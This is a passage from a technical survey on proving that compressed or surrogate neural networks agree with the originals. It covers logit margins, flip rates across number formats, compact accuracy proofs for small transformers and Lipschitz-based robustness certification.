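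Disagreements also concentrate at small margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran their 32,640 predictions twice, once with each text on its own and once in batches of 32. Batching changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the rounding differs slightly. The top token changed in 62 predictions, all with margins below 0.05. Only 4.3% of the predictions had margins that small, and 95.6% of those kept the same top token.

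### Image classifiers

A bilinear digit classifier would be a natural first case for a published coverage curve. Pearce and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to truncation shrinks roughly exponentially as they keep more eigenvectors per digit. In a later paper, they report that keeping only a handful lowers accuracy by about 0.01%, and that networks of different sizes lose similar amounts of accuracy when truncated to the same number of eigenvectors.

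The accuracies of the two networks set a minimum for how often they agree. If the original is right on 98% of images and the surrogate on 97%, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 95%. Coverage can't be calculated from accuracy alone, because it depends on a logit error bound and the margins. For this architecture, the eigenvalue bound derived earlier gives ε(*x*) for any number of eigenvectors kept, and running the truncated network on the test images gives the margins. An engineer could plot coverage against the number of eigenvectors in a few minutes.

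A literature search found no published coverage figure for an image classifier under a worst-case logit bound, though one may exist. The nearest results measure other quantities. Li and colleagues pruned networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and measured the size of the region around an image in which they could certify that the outputs stay within ε. Their probabilistic method certified radii 9–20% larger than a worst-case method did. *T3C* compares its bound with the observed drift in the logits, but not with the margins. VeryDiff's MNIST proofs, described earlier, cover a share of the regions chosen for a benchmark.

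In the measurements by Zhou and colleagues, 9–26% of classification inputs failed the test even with the measured error as ε. No valid bound can be smaller than the actual error, so the 2ε rule could certify at most 74–91% of inputs for those models. A pairwise test could certify more.

### One language model in two number formats

Language models supply much more data on margins, because the same network often runs in several versions that differ only in rounding. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two common 16-bit number formats. FP16 uses 10 bits for a number's digits and 5 for its exponent, while BF16 uses 7 for the digits and 8 for the exponent, so BF16 covers a wider range but rounds about eight times as coarsely. They ran the same model on the same prompts and hardware in both formats, using greedy decoding, which always outputs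 the top-1 token.

Across six models and three benchmarks of maths and coding problems, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. For TinyLlama, with 100 prompts per benchmark and at most 256 new tokens, the outputs differed on 59% of maths problems and 64–70% of coding problems. Repeated runs in one format were identical to the last bit, and all the outputs matched when both runs used 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding caused the differences. For the models other than Qwen, the median first difference came after 34–50 tokens.

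Margins were typically much smaller at steps where the text diverged than at steps where it didn't. For TinyLlama on maths problems, Du and colleagues give a median margin of about 10⁻⁵ at the 59 diverging steps and 5.9 at matched steps from prompts that agreed. The first figure is probably an artefact of plotting on a logarithmic scale, since 30 of the 59 margins were exactly zero, which makes the median zero. Another passage gives the medians as 0 and 2.69. The medians are far apart in both versions, whereas the error that had built up inside the network was about the same size in both groups.

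Du and colleagues estimate the error in a typical logit at about 0.026 by dividing the length of the error vector, 4.63, by the square root of the vocabulary size, 32,000. This is a root-mean-square average, so it can't serve as ε. They mention the 2ε test as a safe alternative but reject it as too loose, because the largest error usually falls on a token that has no chance of coming first. The Euclidean bound from the section on pairwise errors is also loose, since a norm of 4.63 gives a threshold of 6.5, which is above the median margin at the agreeing steps.

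Instead they tried recomputing the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic only when the margin was below 10⁻³, which happened on 0.7–1.4% of steps. On TinyLlama this raised the share of identical outputs on the maths problems from 41% to 63% and increased running time by less than 4%.

The threshold of 10⁻³ is surprisingly small next to errors of 0.026, probably because BF16 logits lie on a coarse grid. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, reports a spacing of 0.0625 to 0.25 for the models she tested, and exact ties for first place at a median of 1.16% of steps. On such a grid, a margin below 10⁻³ must be a tie. The gate fired on 30 of the diverging prompts, and the same number of diverging prompts had a margin of exactly zero. Varying the threshold between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² made little difference.

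The remaining 29 diverging prompts had margins above the threshold, so the margin test accepted the steps where about half of the divergences happened. Du and colleagues attribute these divergences to error that had accumulated earlier in the network, which recomputing the last layer can't remove. A threshold this low is useful for triggering a repair that takes little compute, but it doesn't certify any predictions.

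In two other experiments, neither multiplying the logits by a constant before choosing the token nor rounding them to a grid of width 10⁻³ affected agreement. The first result follows from the scaling argument.

### The share that agrees and the share above the threshold

Two versions of a model usually agree on far more inputs than any margin test accepts. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changes a model's output tokens. They decoded the same requests alone and alongside others in BF16, and counted changed tokens only up to the first difference in each text, because the two runs continue different texts after that. Across five models, the token changed on 0.3–1.3% of steps.

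Chu and colleagues' system checks a step against a slower, reproducible computation whenever the margin falls below a threshold. They use the 2ε rule to decide which thresholds to try, then keep the smallest one that makes every output in a calibration set reproducible. With that threshold, the system checked 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.05% for Qwen2.5-14B and 49.50% for a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For Llama, it checked roughly 40 steps for every step that changed.

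| Comparison | Same top-1 answer | Margin above the threshold | How the threshold was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers rounded to 4 bits (Zhou and colleagues) | 94–97% | 74–91% | Twice the measured error on each input |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, alone and in batches (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | 99.8% | 92.1% | 0.1, just above the largest change observed in a margin (0.086) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, alone and in batches (Chu and colleagues) | 99.5% | 81.4% | Smallest that worked on a calibration set |
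| Qwen2.5-14B, as above | 99.5% | 85.0% | As above |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B, as above | 98.8% | 50.5% | As above |

The third column shows what the coverage would be if someone proved that the errors never exceed those thresholds. Nobody has, and current proof methods would need far higher thresholds. A generic bound, which multiplies together a worst-case amplification factor for each transformer block, would give zero coverage, and *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* concludes that it would be far too loose to be informative.

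The test certifies by far the smallest share of inputs for the reasoning model. Du and colleagues also found that reasoning-tuned models had 1.7 times as many near-ties as instruction-tuned models of the same size, and they suggest that working through a problem step by step involves more uncertain choices.

### A formula for the flip rate

Felicio gives a formula for the share of steps on which the top token changes, which she calls the flip rate:

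$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\;\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta m|.$$

Here Δ*m* is the change in the gap between the original's top two tokens, and ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of steps per unit of margin just above a tie.

1. Suppose compression moves the gap by a small amount *d*. Only steps with a margin below *d* can flip, and they make up a share of about ρ(0)·*d*.
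2. The gap has to shrink for the token to change. Compression widens gaps about as often as it narrows them, so half of those steps flip.
3. Averaging over the sizes of the changes replaces *d* with the mean of |Δ*m*|.

If 2% of steps have margins below 0.1, ρ(0) is about 0.2. A compression method that moves the gap by 0.1 on average should then flip about 1% of tokens.

Felicio studied 802 copies of 19 open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, compressed or perturbed by methods such as rounding weights, pruning them, removing layers and adding random noise. She could test the formula on the 42 pairs of model and text for which she had recomputed the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic, which removes the artificial ties. The formula has no fitted constant, and the median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09 for each of five collections of text. The half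 in step 2 is well supported, since 50.4% of changes near a tie were downward in the median case.

The formula counts only swaps between the first and second tokens. These made up about 87% of flips at moderate compression, so it misses the rest, and its accuracy depends partly on errors that offset each other. It predicts averages and can't identify which steps flip. It also assumes small changes, so it fails at 2 bits per weight, where 94–100% of tokens changed.

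The rounding experiments by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty provide a rough independent check of the formula. Switching from FP16 to BF16 made the changes in the margin eight times as large, in line with BF16's coarser grid. If the formula is right, flips should also rise about eightfold. Over the same 32,640 predictions, there were 45 flips in FP16 and 320 in BF16, a factor of 7.1, which is close given how few flips there were in FP16. There were none in 32-bit arithmetic.

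The same density explains why so many agreeing inputs fail the margin test. For small ε, the share that fails is about 2ε·ρ(0). Dividing by the flip rate, the density cancels, and the number of failures per flip is about

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta m|}.$$

The ratio of inputs that fail the test to inputs whose prediction flips has the worst error in its numerator and the average change in the gap in its denominator. If the average change is 0.1 and the proven ε is 0.5, about 20 inputs fail for each one that flips. A tighter proof lowers this ratio, but can't bring it to 1 as long as the worst error is larger than the average one.

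Felicio also proves a bound on the flip rate using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. The models agree on the top token at any step where the original's probability margin (the top probability minus the second) is more than twice the total variation. This is the 2ε rule with probabilities in place of logits. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) derives a related condition for speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. If the KL divergence between their distributions (a measure of how far apart they are) is at most *K*, a probability margin above $\sqrt{2K}$ guarantees that a greedy draft is accepted. For *K* = 0.02, that margin is 0.2.

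Averaged over many steps, Felicio's condition becomes

$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\overline{TV}}{h} \quad \text{for every } h > 0,$$

where *F*(*h*) is the share of steps with a probability margin below *h* and $\overline{TV}$ is the average total variation. The condition for a single step held at all 2.76 million flips she checked. The bound on the rate was loose, and the compressed models reached a median of only 16% of it. In practice the flip rate was close to the average total variation itself, with a median ratio of 1.05, which she explains by compression disturbing the logits much as random noise would. That ratio is an observed regularity, and it fell to 0.91 for one new model on code.

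A flip rate is also a poor guide to lost accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods that produced nearly the same flip rate on maths problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Training for wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to raise the curve by training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and added a penalty of max(0, *t* − margin) to the usual training loss, so only steps with a margin below *t* were penalized. They set *t* to twice the 99.9th percentile of the change they had measured from batching. This change is already a change in the margin, so applying the margin theorem's factor of 2 counts the error twice. However, when they tried several values on an earlier version of the model, this setting gave the best trade-off between margin width and prediction quality.

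The penalty reduced the number of flips by 35% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, from 197 to 128 over about 30,000 steps. The share of answers that differed between batched and unbatched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. A weaker penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which was within the noise, and removed only 20 flips.

The penalty improved coverage for small ε but reduced it for large ε. The 5th percentile of the margins rose from 0.375 to 0.5, while the 95th percentile fell from 13.9 to 12.0 because the penalty does not reward margins beyond *t*. The share of steps with margins below a threshold fell by 14–19% for thresholds under 2, was about the same at 4, and rose at 8.

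Training with the penalty made flips rarer but did not change the hardware's rounding errors, and the remaining flips were no easier to catch. The median margin of a flip was 0.125 with and without the penalty, while the largest was 0.5 without it and between 0.625 and 0.875 with it. The threshold needed to catch every flip depends on the largest margin, so the share of steps to check went from 8.0% without the penalty to 7.8%, 10.0% or 6.5% with it, depending on its strength, with no clear trend.

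The benefit was also limited to inputs similar to the training data. After training on maths, the model's margins on coding problems were essentially unchanged. All the training experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters.

### Whole texts

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and the test certifies only the tokens before the first step that fails. If step 1 passes, *f* and *g* output the same first token, so they have the same input at step 2 and the error bound applies again. After a step fails, *f* may be continuing a different text from *g*, and a passing test shows only that *f* would choose the same next token if it were given *g*'s text so far. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* makes the same point about decoding a whole sequence at once, where the guarantee depends on the smallest margin at any position.

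If each step passes with probability *p* and steps are independent, a text of *n* steps passes with probability $p^n$. For *p* = 0.99, that is 0.37 at 100 steps and 0.08 at 256 steps. Certifying 90% of 100-step texts would require 99.9% coverage per step. At Llama's 81.4% in the table above, about one 100-step text in a billion would pass.

Without the independence assumption, the share of texts that pass lies between $1 - n(1-p)$, or zero if that is negative, and $p$. If the 1% of failing steps all fell in 1% of the texts, 99% of texts would pass, whereas none would pass if every text contained exactly one failing step.

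Treating flips as independent across steps is a fair approximation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 flips after ordinary fine-tuning in 256 answers averaging 119 tokens, a rate of 0.65% per step. If steps were independent, about 54% of answers would diverge at that rate, and 53.8% did. With the penalty, the same calculation gives 39%, against an observed 38.1%. Felicio found some clustering in speculative decoding, where treating steps as independent overestimated the share of accepted tokens by a little over two percentage points on average. Failures of the margin test may cluster more than flips do, since a hard passage can contain many small margins, but none of these studies measured that.

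Two texts that differ may still say the same thing. In the experiments by Du and colleagues on TinyLlama, 41% of maths answers matched token for token, but 58% reached the same final number. Differences can also change whether an answer is correct. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 answers were correct in only one of the two formats, although the total score only rose from 27% to 28%.

The practical remedy is to run *f* at each step that fails the test and continue from its token. This keeps the chain unbroken, and the added computation is proportional to the share of uncovered steps. Chu and colleagues do this with their reproducible computation as *f*, and on Llama-3.1-8B it added less than half the delay of checking every step. A proven ε would guarantee that the combined system outputs exactly *f*'s text on every prompt. They used a calibrated threshold instead, and the outputs matched on the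 prompts they tried.

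## From certified inputs to a guaranteed accuracy

A margin certificate covers one input, but someone deciding whether to rely on a network usually wants to know how often it is right. Certificates help with this because *f* and *g* give the same answer on every certified input, so *f* is right wherever *g* is both certified and right. Over a distribution *D* of inputs,

$$\text{accuracy}(f) \;\ge\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,g \text{ is correct at } x \text{ and } m_g(x) > 2\varepsilon\,\big].$$

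The same argument gives an upper limit on *f*'s accuracy. The network *f* is also wrong on every certified input that *g* gets wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 minus the share of such inputs.

Suppose 930 of 1,000 labelled images pass the margin test, and *g* is right on 915 of those and wrong on 15. Then *f* is right on at least 915 and at most 985 of the 1,000. The width of this range is the number of images that failed the test, here 70, so a sharper test, such as the pairwise one, narrows it.

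For new images from the same distribution, the 91.5% is an estimate from a sample, and the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval is 89.6%. But someone with 1,000 labelled images could run *f* on them and count its correct answers, which gives a better estimate and needs no ε. The inequality is more useful for making a statement about an entire domain that is too large to enumerate. That requires a way to compute the right-hand side without visiting each input.

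### Compression bounds

Learning theorists used margins and compressed networks together before anyone wrote compact proofs, to study why a network with more weights than training examples still does well on new data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) gave a partial answer in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*. Their argument, with textbook constants, is as follows.

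1. Compress *f* into a surrogate *g* described by *q* numbers, each with *r* possible values. There are then only $r^q$ possible surrogates.
2. Given *m* training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of those surrogates has an error rate on new data at most $\sqrt{(q \ln r + \ln(1/\delta))/(2m)}$ above its error rate on the training data.
3. If compression moves no logit by more than γ on the training inputs, *g* is right wherever *f* gives the correct class a lead of more than 2γ. The training error of *g* is therefore at most the share of training inputs where *f*'s lead is smaller than that or negative.

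With 60,000 training images and a surrogate of 1,000 numbers with 16 possible values each, the term in step 2 is about 15 percentage points. For a network of a million such weights, it is about 480 points, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy.

The margin requirement here applies to *f*, but the resulting guarantee is about *g*. The guarantee doesn't extend to *f* because γ bounds the logit errors only on the training inputs, and *f* could differ from *g* by any amount on new ones. A worst-case ε also bounds the difference on new inputs, which extends the guarantee to *f*.

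### When a proof counts a sequence as correct

The most complete example of a guaranteed accuracy is still the work of Gross and colleagues on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The proofs cover all 16.8 million possible sequences, although each model saw less than 2.5% of them in training. The task makes such proofs easier because a formula gives the correct answer for any sequence. There is no such formula for which digit an image shows, so a similar proof for an image classifier would have to take its labels from data.

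These models have one layer, which contains a single attention head, and no other nonlinearity. Their logits are a sum of three parts:

- The copying part. Each number in the sequence contributes a fixed row of scores, weighted by the attention it receives. A number typically gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and its row favours the number itself, by about 22 on average over the other answers.
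- The position part, which depends on where the numbers stand in the sequence. It is tiny.
- The direct path, the route from the last number that skips attention. It is also small.

The model is right if the correct answer has a higher logit than every wrong answer. For each wrong answer, a proof computes the correct answer's margin from the explained part of the model, then subtracts the most that the unexplained parts could contribute to the wrong answer. It counts the sequence as correct only if the result is positive for every wrong answer.

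Suppose the copying part puts the correct answer 12 ahead. If the direct path can reduce that lead by at most 5 and the position part by at most 1, a lead of at least 6 remains and the sequence counts as correct. If the proof can only show that the direct path reduces the lead by at most 13, the sequence counts as wrong, even though the model may answer it correctly. This is the pairwise margin test from earlier, with the explained part as the surrogate. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by replacing whatever it leaves out with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues use the worst possible values instead, and call this pessimal ablation.

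### Counting many sequences at once

Checking every sequence in this way would take as long as running the model on all of them, so the proofs use one check to cover many sequences. The cubic proof, named for how its computation grows with vocabulary size, relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average.

A weighted average can't be more extreme than its most extreme member. Used directly, this fact guarantees only 0% accuracy, because the worst case puts all the attention on something other than the largest number. Gross and colleagues prove a finer version that keeps the attention weights realistic. For example, if the model is right on (12, 12, 55, 20) and (30, 30, 55, 20), with the first three numbers in any order, it is also right on (12, 30, 55, 20). It is therefore enough to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

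Suppose the largest number is 55, the last is 20, and two of the first three positions hold smaller numbers. If 50 of the 55 candidates for a smaller number pass the check, each of those two positions can hold any of the 50, and the 55 can go in any of the first three positions. The proof then counts 3 × 50² = 7,500 of the 9,075 sequences as correct, after 55 checks.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid the loop over the third number. For each pair of largest number and last number, they check a single worst case among sequences whose smaller numbers all lie at least some gap below the largest. If it passes, every sequence with at least that gap counts as correct, and sequences with closer numbers count as wrong. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5. Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than running the model on every sequence, but a checker needs only the finished table of gaps,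 so the search doesn't lengthen the proof.

### The mean+diff trick

Dropping the loop creates a new source of looseness. The direct path depends on the last number and the rival answer, and the copying part on the largest number and the rival answer. A short proof can't try every combination of all three. If it takes the worst case of each part separately, it may use different rivals for the two parts, which no real sequence allows.

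Formally, the task is to find a lower bound for $f(x, y) + g(y, z)$ while looping over only two variables at a time (here *f* and *g* are just two functions that share the variable *y*). Minimising each function separately lets *y* take different values in the two. The mean+diff trick averages *g* over *z*, adds the average to *f*, and bounds what is left over:

$$\min_{x,y,z} \big[f(x,y) + g(y,z)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\big[f(x,y) + \bar g(y)\big] + \min_{y,z}\big[g(y,z) - \bar g(y)\big].$$

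Suppose *y* can be 1 or 2. When *y* = 1, *f* is 10 and *g* is −10 ± 1. When *y* = 2, *f* is −10 and *g* is 10 ± 1. In both cases *z* determines the sign of the ±1, so the minimum of *f* + *g* is −1. Minimising *f* and *g* separately gives a bound of −10 − 11 = −21. With the trick, $f + \bar g$ is 0 for both values of *y* and the remainder $g - \bar g$ is at least −1, so the bound is −1, which is exact.

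The inequality always holds, but it gives a better bound only if *g* varies much less with *z* than with *y*. The direct path meets this condition because its main effect is a bias towards larger answers that is nearly the same whatever the last number is, so averaging over last numbers keeps most of it. Gross and colleagues report that the trick doubled the average guarantee of the sub-cubic proof, from 34.9% to 70.2%, for about the same amount of computation. The gain was smaller for longer inputs. On models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the guarantee rose from 48.6% to 56.1%.

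### The guarantees

The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 models, whose average true accuracy is 99.92%.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention scores, SVD only | 4 million | 28.4% |
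| Low-rank direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, SVD only | 2 million | 0.0003% |
| Both low-rank | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Attention error bounded one matrix at a time | 2 million | 31.6% |

The low-rank proofs give weaker guarantees than the sub-cubic proof and save no operations at this size. Their number of operations grows more slowly, but this would be an advantage only with a larger vocabulary. All the proofs in the table except brute force, which just runs the model, multiply out the matrices of the copying part in full, because Gross and colleagues found no shorter way to bound that part.

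The "SVD only" rows use the earlier √2 bound from the largest singular value instead of the max row-diff trick. The appendix confirms this for the attention scores, and the direct-path row presumably works the same way.

The figure of 0.0003% (more precisely, $3.38 \times 10^{-6}$) corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. There are 64 sequences in which all four numbers are equal, and the copying part favours the right answer for all numbers except roughly the smallest seven, which also leaves about 57. The algorithm treats these sequences separately and computes the direct path exactly for them, so the proof almost certainly certified only sequences of four equal numbers.

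Proofs that treat the matrix of attention scores as a single component gave tighter guarantees for models in which that treatment was closer to exact. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that a more faithful explanation yields a better bound for the same length of proof.

The cubic proof also works on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it guaranteed accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

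These accuracies hold when all sequences are equally likely. A proof bounds the accuracy within each group of sequences, so reweighting the groups gives a guarantee for another distribution, though it may be loose if the likely sequences fall in groups with crude bounds. The proofs also use real-number arithmetic, but the computer evaluated them in floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues leave that gap to future work and expect existing methods to close it.

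### Why small errors multiply

The attention error from the earlier table of bounds is the product of four leftover matrices whose entries look like random noise. A number's attention score rises by about 7 for each step up in size, before the scaling that precedes the softmax, and the largest error within any row is under 1.85. The error is harmless in practice because it can cancel only about a quarter of the difference in score between neighbouring numbers.

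The proofs have to establish this without multiplying the four matrices together. The method that handles one matrix at a time gives a bound of 97, and an effect that large could cancel a lead of 14 steps. Only about 40% of sequences have a largest number at least 14 above every smaller one, and the guarantee was 31.6%. An effect as large as the Frobenius bound of 2,732 could cancel a lead of about 390 steps. No two numbers are more than 63 apart, so a proof that used this bound could certify hardly any sequence with two different numbers in it.

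These bounds are loose because they allow for the worst possible alignment between matrices. A matrix stretches some directions much more than others, and the product of the norms allows for the case where each matrix sends its output exactly along the direction that the next one stretches most. Random matrices don't line up like this. Each entry of their product is a sum of many positive and negative terms that mostly cancel.

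If two matrices have independent random entries with mean zero and share a dimension of size *n*, the Frobenius norm of their product is typically the product of their norms divided by $\sqrt n$. Here the four norms multiply to 1,932, and there are three joins of size 32, so the estimate is $1{,}932 / 32^{3/2} \approx 10.7$. The true norm is about 12. The worst-case bound of 1,932 is about 160 times too large because it ignores cancellation, which shrinks the norm by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{32}$ at each join. With ten joins, these factors would multiply to about 34 million.

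Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. Proving that the errors cancel requires a reason why they cancel, and if the errors have no structure, there may be no proof shorter than the full multiplication. They speculate that this problem is common in neural networks. If so, that would explain why the weights-only bounds for rounding and the Lipschitz bounds for TinyLlama, described earlier, were so far above the measured errors.

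### Follow-up proofs

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks they trained to combine two permutations of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran about three times as fast as brute force, a modest speedup compared with the cubic proof above, which needed about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and the rest got a weaker guarantee or none.

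These proofs can also help compare explanations of how a network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount that two earlier papers on the same task gave contradictory explanations of the same model, with no agreed way to choose between them. Wu and colleagues tried to prove accuracy bounds from those explanations alone and got only trivial ones. Their own explanation, which includes more detail about how the weights relate to one another, gave the bounds reported above. A failed proof shows that an explanation leaves too much of the network unaccounted for, though not that it is false.

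Neither of these projects had to deal with the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which process each token separately and hold a large share of a language model's weights. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied these layers in small transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed third number. They aimed for a non-vacuous bound on the layer's behaviour, computed in time proportional to its number of weights, which is too little time to run the layer on every pair of inputs. A bound on this layer alone does not guarantee the whole model's accuracy.

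They found that the layer behaves like a numerical integral. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value comes from a trigonometric identity. The difference between the layer and the formula is then the error of a rectangle rule, which mathematicians know how to bound. Where such an explanation exists, a short proof can use the structure in what looked like noise. So far, researchers have had to find each explanation by hand, on networks trained for a single mathematical task.

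### Typical-case estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest that a proof could use the error that the unexplained parts are likely to produce, instead of the largest error they could produce. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which proposes treating quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The estimate of 10.7 above is a small example. It assumes that the four matrices are independent, takes almost no computation, and is much closer to the true value than the worst-case bound.

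The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Christiano and his co-authors developed this idea, also funded the work of Gross and colleagues. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* says that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal and that the compact proofs are valuable mainly as a starting point for alternatives. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether proofs can scale, and argue that the answer depends largely on whether researchers can explain large networks faithfully.

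A typical-case estimate can be too low, and the margin theorem does not apply if ε is too low. In 100 trials on the same small transformers, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values of the same size and multiplied the matrices together. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value is just under 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. A bound of 1.31 would therefore be wrong for at least one row of the matrix, with no warning of the error.

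The noise was larger than chance predicts because training had shaped it. The errors are bigger for larger numbers, and Gross and colleagues offer a likely reason. When the largest number in a random sequence is high, the next one down tends to be further below it, so an error there does less harm and training does less to remove it. Someone who noticed this pattern could revise the estimate upwards, and Christiano and colleagues intend estimates to change in this way as people find new arguments. But the quality of the estimate is limited by the arguments found so far.

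Putting the random matrices into the network permanently would make the independence assumption true. The statistics would then hold, but only for the modified network, and relating its answers to the original's would take another error bound.

If ε is only a typical value, the loss matters more for certifying a single input than for estimating accuracy. Accuracy is an average over many inputs, so an estimate that is slightly low for some and slightly high for others can still be close. A certificate covers one input, so errors can't average out. Passing the margin test then only makes it likely that *f* and *g* agree at that input, and an adversary who chooses the input can look for one where they disagree.

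## Comparison with robustness certification

An adversary who chooses the input can cause errors even when there is only one network and no surrogate. For many trained image classifiers, a change to the pixels that no person would notice can change the predicted class. Attack programs find these altered images, called adversarial examples, with little computation. A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of an input. The proof uses the same inequality as the margin theorem, but the network stays fixed and the input varies.

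### From a margin to a radius

Suppose that a network *g* has Lipschitz constant *L*, so that moving its input by a Euclidean distance *r* moves its vector of logits by at most *Lr*. Let *a* be the top class at *x*, let *j* be any rival, and let *u* be the change in the logits when the input moves from *x* to *x′*. Then

$$g_a(x') - g_j(x') = \big(g_a(x) - g_j(x)\big) + (u_a - u_j) \ge m_g(x) - \sqrt2\,\|u\|_2 \ge m_g(x) - \sqrt2\,L r.$$

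The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the section on pairwise errors, with *u* in place of the error vector. Class *a* therefore stays on top for every movement shorter than the certified radius,

$$\frac{m_g(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

In the running example the margin is 1.8, so with *L* = 1 the radius is 1.27. This is also the largest Euclidean logit error that the example could tolerate, as computed earlier. The arithmetic is the same whether replacing the network or moving the input changed the logits.

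*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built for this kind of certificate, gives a version for other distance measures. If inputs and logits are both measured in the *p*-norm, the denominator is $2^{1/q}L$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For Euclidean distance, *p* = *q* = 2 and the denominator is $\sqrt{2}L$. If distance is the largest change in any single entry, then *q* = 1 and the condition becomes $m_g(x) > 2Lr$, which is the 2ε rule with ε = *Lr*.

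Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes can give a larger certified radius, just as pairwise bounds can let the margin test certify more predictions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) checks, for each rival *j*, that *a*'s lead over *j* exceeds $L_{aj}\,r$, where $L_{aj}$ limits how fast that lead can change.

### Finding a usable Lipschitz constant

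Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that a composition of functions has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of the individual constants. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value and ReLU's is 1, so the product of the linear layers' largest singular values is a valid *L* for the whole network.

For ordinary networks this product is far too large, for the same reason the bounds on attention errors were loose. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, because their scores multiply one linear function of the input by another. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with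 certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Researchers therefore build networks with a known constant, usually 1, by keeping every layer's constant at 1 or below. One method adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. The resulting matrices are close to orthogonal, but not guaranteed to be exactly so. Another method computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters θ through a formula such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, whose result is always orthogonal. A third uses an optimiser whose steps stay within the set of orthogonal matrices. After training, one forward pass gives both the prediction and its radius.

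A large margin in an ordinary network is weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image for a standard network, ResNet-56, and for a 1-Lipschitz network. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34, which is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

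### Bound propagation

A verifier can also certify robustness without a Lipschitz constant, by propagating a whole region of inputs through the network. VeryDiff does this for two networks at once, but certifying robustness requires only one. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value.

Suppose two inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and each may change by 0.1. One hidden neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$, which lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and another computes $x_1 - x_2$, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both stay positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. If A's logit is the sum of the two neurons, adding their intervals gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4. But the sum is $2x_1$, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If B's logit is always 1.7, A wins everywhere in the region, but interval propagation can't prove it. A zonotope could, because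 it represents both neurons in terms of the same inputs.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a two-layer network in which the rival class's score always stays at least 0.3 below the leading class's, but the bound from interval propagation puts it up to 0.6 above. More precise methods exist, but deciding robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so most current verifiers use somewhat loose bounds.

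### Randomised smoothing

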